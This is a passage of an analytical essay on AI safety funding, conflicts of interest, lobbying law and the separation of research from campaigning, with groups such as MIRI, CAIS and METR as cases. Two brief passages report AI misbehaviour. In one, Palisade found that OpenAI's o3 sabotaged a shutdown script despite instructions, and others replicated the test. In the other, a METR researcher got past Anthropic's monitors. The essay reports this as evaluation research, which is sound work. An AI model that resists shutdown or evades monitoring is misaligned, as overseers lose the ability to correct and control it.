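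The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supports both research and campaigning. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts its 2025 round at $34.33 million, about 86 percent of it for AI. Coefficient Giving committed about 12 times as much to AI that year. According to *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, SFF would have used another $15 million partly to add $290,000 for CAIS, the research charity, and nearly three times as much, $840,000, for its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund.

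The Future of Life Institute (FLI) can pay for its own campaigns. In 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time.

AI companies and governments pay for research too. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tallinn and several foundations as backers of a fund for safety research. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a £27 million program for alignment research, whose supporters include Anthropic. A company can fund alignment research without hurting its business, and may benefit from the results, but it has no such reason to fund a campaign to ban its main product. A group that gives up research for campaigning therefore also gives up company funding.

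### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, the Washington advocacy group that Jason Green-Lowe directed, closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In two years it had held 406 meetings with congressional staff, mostly to promote strong AI safety laws, including a licensing system with independent audits. Three congressional offices had accepted its edits to draft bills.

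A former employee who looked into the closure found three likely causes. The group had hired too quickly, and disagreements about direction led two founding team members to leave early. Funders also held advocacy to a higher standard than research, because a clumsy campaign can make an issue partisan or lock in a bad law, while a weak research project usually wastes only the grant. The main funders also employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy specialists, which may have made research proposals easier for them to judge. The former employee estimated that advocacy received less than 3 percent of AI safety funding.

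The employee at first blamed funders' opposition to advocacy, but gave more weight to the group's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders. SFF had backed the group more than once, so the closure is weak evidence that funders reject campaigning itself. It does show that a campaign group is vulnerable when only a few large donors will consider funding it. US tax law further shrinks the pool of donors, since many foundations and donor funds cannot give to groups that mainly lobby.

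MIRI was in a stronger position when it turned to campaigning because it did not need a foundation's approval to change direction. In 2021 an anonymous donor had given it cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million, and Buterin had added about $4.4 million. Participants in a later forum discussion believed that MIRI could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy for the work MIRI considered most important. Some thought the foundation avoided anyone who might embarrass it, and that grantees learned to moderate their public statements without being told to. The claim about grantees is hard to check because one that had softened its statements to keep a grant would be unlikely to admit it.

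The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) promised to match the first $1.6 million of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, which meant it would pay only if other donors gave too. SFF says it uses these pledges partly to make recipients more independent, and its selection process favored applicants who accepted them. Matching rewards groups that can raise money from the public, which is probably easier for MIRI, with its best-selling book about extinction, than for the mathematicians who left it in 2024.

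### Donors with shares in AI companies

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. Financial ties between AI safety funders and AI companies are older than Anthropic. Campos and Schiff describe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* how Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's lead donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

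| Funder | Main source of money | Tie to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | Tallinn invested in DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Future of Life Institute | Buterin's 2021 gift | Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave $10 million in 2015 |
| AI Safety Fund | companies and foundations | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contribute directly |

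Critics used these ties against METR after Amodei proposed it as an evaluator in September 2026. The commentator Kevin Bass (2026) said that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, held more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock and paid for most of the network around METR. He wrongly concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." METR has taken no money from AI companies, and it does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its funders.

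The evidence better supports a weaker version of the charge, that some of METR's money probably comes from people who invested in Anthropic. METR lists Schmidt Sciences and grants recommended by SFF among its sources of support. It bans donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but not from outside investors.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman makes the structural argument without claiming that anyone is corrupt. He asks readers to imagine that oil companies' investors had paid for the groups that inspect oil companies. He expects defenders to reply that some of the billionaire investors have moved their Anthropic shares into charitable vehicles. That limits the donor's personal gain, but the charity will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and its grantees can hope for larger grants.

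So far these investments have not kept grantees quiet. SFF supported MIRI and recommended more money for CAIS, and leaders of both signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. That is reassuring about those two campaigners but less so about an evaluator, which could be lenient through small choices in a technical report.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organizations, has published a standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that it checks for current employment at an AI company but misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence by the evaluator's own position, requiring that it hold no equity in the company and not depend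 on it. An evaluator could go further with little effort by asking its large donors to declare their AI investments and publishing the answers.

The issue is likely to grow. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth to charity, and the company's shares began trading in November. If much of that money goes to AI safety, many of the groups that judge Anthropic could come to depend on its founders for funding, including groups that would not accept money from the company itself.

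### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, the news site Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and protecting AI models. The CAIS Action Fund was sponsoring the bill, which came to require developers to hire outside auditors. Critics accused Hendrycks of promoting a law that would bring his own company customers.

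Hendrycks soon gave up his shares in Gray Swan and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. He also challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their own AI investments. He could no longer profit from the bill through Gray Swan, but critics could still ask why he had taken a stake in such a company while his organization was lobbying. The dispute was a poor way to judge the bill. The AI companies that opposed it had far more money at stake, so a legislator who ignored everyone with a financial interest would have had few informed people to consult.

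Hendrycks has also advised two AI companies, xAI from 2023 and Scale AI from 2024, for a salary of one dollar each. The token salary removes most of the financial motive, but an adviser may still be partial because he values the access or comes to like the people. In November 2026 CAIS singled out Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, even though xAI had done far worse in FLI's index. Possible innocent explanations are that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and that it advertises its concern for safety more than xAI does. But a critic can fairly ask whether the advisory role influenced the choice, and CAIS would best protect itself by mentioning Hendrycks's advisory roles whenever it attacks or praises an AI company.

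### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, Musk was suing OpenAI over its departure from its nonprofit mission. OpenAI used the lawsuit to look for hidden interests behind its critics, subpoenaing at least seven nonprofits, including FLI and Encode, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the subpoenas in a post on X. He said OpenAI found it suspicious that several organizations came out against its restructuring after Musk sued, according to the October 2025 news report *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case.

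OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk was paying for the opposition, because Encode had chosen to take part in his lawsuit and he had once been a major donor to FLI. But Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI had also demanded private messages about California's SB 53, which was not at issue in the lawsuit, and he considered this intimidation. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly expressed discomfort.

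Whatever OpenAI intended, a small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena even if its files contain nothing embarrassing. Campaigning carried a risk here that pure research mostly avoids, because a group that only publishes test results gives a company fewer grounds to argue that the group's files are relevant to a lawsuit.

### The backlash of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, with a series of posts accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that two Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate." Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

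Coxon should have been hard to discredit because he had acted against his own interest, but critics attacked his ideology instead of his financial motives. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepted that Coxon's fears were heartfelt but described him as a longtime believer in AI doom whose allies had planned the publicity. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients was booking his interviews, although he had denied working with outside organizations. If the sources are right, Coxon misled people about his publicity, but this would not show that he misdescribed Anthropic, and two people who worked there had supported him.

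In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out where the criticism came from. Using AI tools, he searched Twitter for keywords, collected over 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult," that AI safety belongs to the "woke left," and that METR is untrustworthy. Each line of attack spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

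Johnston concluded that much of the backlash came from accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. He named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, an industry-affiliated political group. But he also found heavy posting from people with no known industry ties, and from a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

This is good evidence that people with a stake in avoiding regulation took a large part in the backlash, but much weaker evidence that anyone coordinated it. Johnston picked accounts because they were making these arguments, so his sample can't show what share of all critics had industry ties. The timing doesn't prove coordination either, because a thread with 173 million views would produce a spike of criticism with or without a plan. Payments, shared instructions or identical wording would be more convincing.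 Running the same search on accounts that praised Coxon would also help, by showing how many had links to safety groups.

Johnston also has an interest. Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, lists him as running corporate campaigns about AI, and OpenAI had subpoenaed his organization, the Midas Project. He concedes that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread the message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism.

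### Two theories about who profits from fear

One of the longest attacks on METR is *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that opposes online censorship. Its founder, Mike Benz, served in the first Trump administration. The paper describes a self-reinforcing system in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicize alarming incidents, donors subsidize journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. It calls the people involved "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts."

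Its main points against METR are that the chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR works with RAND, a research organization that gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Neither has any bearing on whether METR measures AI correctly. Federal funding is also odd evidence of partisanship, since RAND has received it under presidents of both parties.

Alexander's essay, published three weeks later, rebuts a related theory, that AI companies invented the danger to make money. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also points out that company leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky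 in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Finally, Alexander argues that the supposed plots would be very stupid.

The first two arguments are strong evidence that the fear is sincere, but they don't show that a company's policy proposals are disinterested. Someone who sincerely fears AI can still prefer rules that suit his own company. The arguments also leave much of the foundation's attack unanswered, because its main complaint is about who gains power when people are afraid, and sincere people can gain power too.

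### How much protection neutrality buys

People attacked METR over both its alleged politics and its industry ties, even though it had already done most of what critics of campaigning recommend. Eagleman (2026), in *The New York Post just named the group Silicon Valley wants*, called it a "far-left" group. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thought METR was too close to Anthropic to restrain the company. Gyges quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

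METR's new prominence explains these attacks better than anything it had said about policy. Johnston thinks Amodei's proposal probably drew the critics' attention. Few people outside the field had much reason to care about METR's politics until it seemed likely to help judge which models were safe. Any group in that position can expect opponents to look into its donors, friends and opinions, whether or not it campaigns.

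Neutrality still seems to have helped METR. Opponents could not quote it demanding a ban, so the Foundation for Freedom Online brought up immigration instead. METR also kept its access despite the attacks. On October 15, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Critics like Gyges can reasonably see this as further evidence that the two are close, since Anthropic chose the evaluator.

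Yet if METR does favor Anthropic, its criticisms of the company deserve more belief. A lenient evaluator might report danger in half the cases where it is real and in 2 percent of those where it isn't. Starting from even odds, a warning from that evaluator should raise the estimated probability of danger to 96 percent, while a reassurance should lower it only to 34 percent. The charge of favoritism is therefore little reason to doubt METR's finding that its researcher could get past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but more reason to doubt its agreement that a risk was low.

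This protection is expensive, because METR does without the AI companies' money but, as Barnes says, has to compete with them for staff. It may also work only on people who look closely at METR's research. No one appears to have polled undecided readers before and after the September attacks, and posts by committed critics can't show whether those readers trusted METR more than they would have trusted a group that wants a ban.

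## Ways of separating research from campaigning

An organization that wants to campaign without weakening its research can split into two legal bodies, give its research and campaigning different names, staff and funders, or change how it does the research. The legal split is common in the United States, but it probably does the least for credibility. Tax law limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying, but lobbying is a small part of most campaigns, and limiting it does little to reduce bias.

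### Charities and their lobbying arms

Most American research nonprofits are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Their donors can usually deduct gifts, and in return the charity must limit its lobbying. An advocacy organization under section 501(c)(4) can't offer donors that deduction, but the IRS allows it to lobby as its "sole or primary activity." A charity that loses its status by lobbying too much cannot then become a 501(c)(4), so a group that expects to lobby heavily has good reason to set up a separate 501(c)(4) early.

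By default, the IRS asks whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of a charity's work. It considers all the circumstances, including the time that volunteers give, and a charity that goes too far in a single year can lose its tax exemption. This is hard to plan around because the test has no fixed number. Most charities can choose a spending test instead, which IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out as a sliding scale. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, according to *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser*, and a charity of that size would have this limit:

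| Part of the year's spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $5.6 million | 5% | $280,000 |
| **$7.1 million** | | **$505,000** |

The limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. The statute, in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, allows only a quarter of the limit for appeals to the public, or $126,250 in this example. A charity that goes over either limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess. If the charity in this example spent $200,000 on public appeals and nothing on meetings with legislators, it would be well within the overall limit but would still owe about $18,400. A charity risks its tax exemption only if it lobbies excessively over a four-year period.

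CAIS set up its Action Fund as a 501(c)(4) in 2023. According to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax returns, the fund spent $2.39 million in 2024, including $501,237 in lobbying fees. A charity with the same budget could have spent only about $270,000 on lobbying under the sliding scale. The Action Fund's lobbying doesn't count toward CAIS's own limit, because the statute combines affiliated groups' lobbying only when all of them are charities. But CAIS can't avoid the limit by giving the fund charitable money to lobby with.

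### Why most campaigning is not lobbying

According to *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser*, the institute expected to spend $3.2 million on outreach in 2026, about six times what the sliding scale would let a charity with its projected budget spend on lobbying. That doesn't suggest it planned to break any rule, because the legal definition of lobbying is narrow. eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the definition that goes with the spending test. An appeal to the public counts only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and encourages people to act. A message to a legislator counts if it does the first two. Applied to AI, the rules work out roughly like this:

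| What the charity does | Is it lobbying? |
|---|---|
| Publishes a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone | No, if it names no legislation |
| Praises the Sanders and Casar bill in a newsletter | No, if it doesn't encourage readers to act |
| Praises the bill and lists the undecided senators on the committee | Usually yes |
| Asks readers to call their senators about the bill | Yes |
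| Tells a senator's aide that the bill should pass | Yes |
| Tells the aide how an AI system might escape control | No, if it doesn't discuss a particular proposal |
| Gives technical advice that a committee has requested in writing | No |

A proposal can count as specific legislation before anyone introduces it, so the boundary is sometimes unclear. In one example in the regulation, people send their legislators a coupon printed with "I support a drug-free America." This isn't lobbying, because the phrase doesn't refer to any particular bill. A letter that asks Congress to take extinction risk seriously seems similar. A letter that asks for the ban in a draft bill the charity supports would probably count as lobbying.

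A treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representative begins to negotiate it with other countries. Until then, MIRI could spend freely on promoting its draft agreement, but a bill to carry out the agreement in the United States would count as legislation.

The regulation also exempts "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research." A report on pesticides can qualify even if it concludes that Congress should ban them, as long as it covers their advantages fully enough for readers to reach their own view. A fact sheet that leaves out experiments supporting the other side doesn't qualify. A charity can lose the exemption later. If it writes a report mainly for a lobbying campaign and then mails it out with a request that readers write to Congress, it may have to count what it paid for the report in the previous six months as lobbying. It can avoid this by first sending the report,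 without the request, to people such as journalists and academics.

This is a sensible standard for any research by a campaigning group, but it applies only to work that expresses a view on specific legislation. Without coming near the limit, a charity could publish ten sound papers on how to enforce a halt and none on whether a halt is wise.

The November 2026 statement against Anthropic shows how little the legal split separates research from campaigning. CAIS, the research charity, organized it and did not need to use its lobbying arm, the Action Fund, because the statement proposes no law. It was still the most confrontational thing CAIS has done, and it carries the same name as CAIS's benchmarks.

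### Separate names, staff and funders

Readers will see two organizations as separate only if they can notice differences between them. The CAIS Action Fund has its own executive director, Varun Krovi, a former congressional chief of staff with more than 15 years in policy and advocacy, according to the fund's *Action Fund Team*. Few people who run benchmarks could do that job, so the split has a practical use. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, is also the fund's president. He worked about five hours a week for the fund in 2024, without pay. The fund had only two voting board members that year, one of them independent. It also gives the same San Francisco suite as the one listed for CAIS in Benevity's *Center for Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, and the fund's tax return lists "AI safety and policy research" among its main programs.

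A legislator who distrusts the Action Fund has little reason to trust CAIS more. Their connection is not improper, though. CAIS has been open about it, and sharing an office saves money.

Conjecture and ControlAI had different names from the start, but this did less to separate them than it might have because the same people kept appearing at both. The Agent Foundations team separated more completely from MIRI when it left in 2024, but then struggled to raise money. Sharing a funder with MIRI would have solved that problem, but critics could have pointed to the connection.

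METR did nothing to associate itself with MIRI's campaign, but critics can already link the two through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has helped to fund both.

Leicht makes a related argument about political spending in *The Flood*. If AI safety money flows through a few similar groups, opponents can treat them as one target, raise money against them and defeat them cheaply. He wants donors to fund groups with different politics that sometimes oppose each other. His main example is a New York congressional primary in which safety donors and their industry opponents both spent heavily and the safety donors' candidate lost. This is evidence about elections, not research, and Leicht says he is biased because he likes a federal bill that the main safety groups opposed. But his point about a single target also applies to research groups, because two organizations with the same donors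 and staff will look like one to an opponent even if they are legally separate.

Separating research from campaigning can also obscure shared funding. Public First Action, an AI safety group that is a 501(c)(4), passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticizes the group for keeping its donors anonymous while campaigning for AI companies to be more transparent. Charities can generally withhold donors' names too, so splitting an organization in two doesn't create the anonymity, but it makes it harder for a reader to find out whether one donor pays for both a study and the campaign that cites it. A research group could easily fix this by publishing a list of the large donors, board members and staff it shares with any campaign.

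A research group's ability to publish results that hurt the campaign is a better test of its independence than its legal form. The group needs control of its own publications and enough money of its own to keep working if the campaigners object. A team inside MIRI with a guaranteed budget could therefore be more independent than a separate charity that depends on the campaign's grants.

### Safeguards in the research itself

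One of the best examples of preregistration in AI safety is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), from the research group Active Site. The study recruited 153 novices to try laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, not a meaningful difference.

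The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent. A researcher who wanted to raise the alarm could have led with those figures, but Active Site had named its main measure in advance, so it had to lead with the null result. The trial is weaker evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, and preregistration can't fix that. Preregistration is also a poor fit for exploratory work, because someone looking for unexpected behavior in a new model can't list it beforehand. There is no well-known case of a group that campaigns for a halt preregistering a study.

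Disclosing a policy position is easier. Segerie does it in his case for advocacy, and Barnett and Scher do it in their research agenda. But disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A reader who knows that MIRI wants a halt still has to judge how much that affects a given paper.

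Outside replication gives readers firmer evidence. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous behavior and briefs policymakers about it, gave OpenAI's o3 math problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, even though Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then reran the test. They suspected that the model was confused because it also had instructions to finish the problems. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped.

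Palisade responded by testing more models and wordings. It found that some models still interfered despite explicit instructions, and that how often they did so depended heavily on the wording. The first headline and the view that confusion explained everything were therefore both too simple. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since Palisade wants people to worry about losing control of AI and Google sells it. That mattered little because each could run the other's test, though nobody outside a company can do this with its unreleased models.

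The most ambitious safeguard is for opponents to design a study together, so that neither side can later reject the method. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical, to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group changed its views much. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20 percent for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics with 0.12 percent. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

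This did rule out that the two sides merely hadn't heard each other's arguments, though it looks like a failure. A narrower question might work better. For example, MIRI and someone who doubts that a halt is enforceable could agree on how cheap evasion would have to be for the draft treaty to fail before running the simulation of a developer spreading its training over many small sites. No campaigning group seems to have tried this.

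All of these methods protect a single study, and do much less about which studies a group chooses to run.

### When another group turns radical

A research group can follow every rule above and still suffer for what someone else in its movement does. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had reportedly made. The activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, which wants a ban on superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Stop AI and PauseAI, a separate group, put out statements condemning violence. PauseAI already barred its members from any illegal activity.

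Leicht had warned two months earlier that a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters." Sociologists call the extreme wing of a movement its radical flank and have found that it can help moderates as well as harm them.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 with two experiments on 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, whose tactics and demands the researchers varied. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants supported the moderate group more. The moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

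In a study published in 2024, Markus Ostarek, Simpson, Cathy Rogers and James Ozden looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that wasn't involved, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

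This was a survey rather than an experiment, so it can't rule out other causes. The UN climate summit in Egypt took place at the same time, and people who followed the news that week would have heard about both. Simpson worked on both studies, and Rogers and Ozden worked for Social Change Lab, which studies protest for people who want to use it. Rogers told Transformer that a radical flank can also "bring the whole movement down," particularly if people act violently.

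These results offer AI safety groups only limited comfort. They measured whether people supported a moderate group, not whether they believed its research. The comparison also works only if people know the two groups are separate. Friends of the Earth is decades older than Just Stop Oil, and few people would confuse them. Leicht's worry is most convincing where groups are harder to tell apart. Someone who first hears about AI safety because of a threat against OpenAI may not know that Stop AI, MIRI and METR are different organizations, and anyone who looks them up will find overlapping donors and friendships.

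The groups' statements after the threat were probably the best they could do at short notice. A rule published years before an incident, like PauseAI's, is better evidence of a real difference than a condemnation issued the day after.

### Two older models

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) has done research and campaigned under one name since students and faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded it in 1969. It has campaigned against space weapons, and for years it also kept a public database of satellites in orbit that people on every side of that debate used. They could check its entries against other records, regardless of UCS's views on weapons. For much the same reason, CAIS's political work has not discredited its benchmarks.

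UCS's climate work is more contentious. In 2017 Brenda Ekwurzel of UCS and colleagues found that emissions traced to 90 large producers of fossil fuels and cement accounted for about 57 percent of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1880. UCS wanted such companies to pay for climate damage, which clearly influenced the choice of question. The study was peer reviewed at an academic journal, and opponents could examine the emissions data. Still, combining research with campaigning had already brought UCS legal pressure. In 2016 the chairman of the House science committee subpoenaed UCS and other groups over their contacts with state prosecutors who were investigating ExxonMobil, much as OpenAI later subpoenaed its critics.

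The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, assesses published research and does none of its own. Its rules require reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. An author can write that a temperature target would require emissions to fall by a certain amount, but not that governments should adopt the target. Government delegates then approve the report's summary line by line.

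That process makes it hard for governments to disown the result, but it also gives them influence over the text. In 2014 they removed figures showing emissions by country income group from a summary, because the grouping could have affected which countries had to cut emissions. The panel's neutrality also didn't protect it from attack. When critics found that its 2007 report had wrongly said Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, they used the error against climate science as a whole. An outside review followed, and the panel adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

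MIRI could not follow the IPCC's rule without giving up its main purpose, so UCS is the more realistic model for it. The field as a whole can have both kinds of organization. The International AI Safety Report already works somewhat like the IPCC, though faster, and it shows that the rule can apply to a document while the people who write it remain free to campaign. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, put his own name to the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Someone who thinks he is wrong about that can still read the report to see what a large panel, including people who disagree with him, was willing to put in writing.
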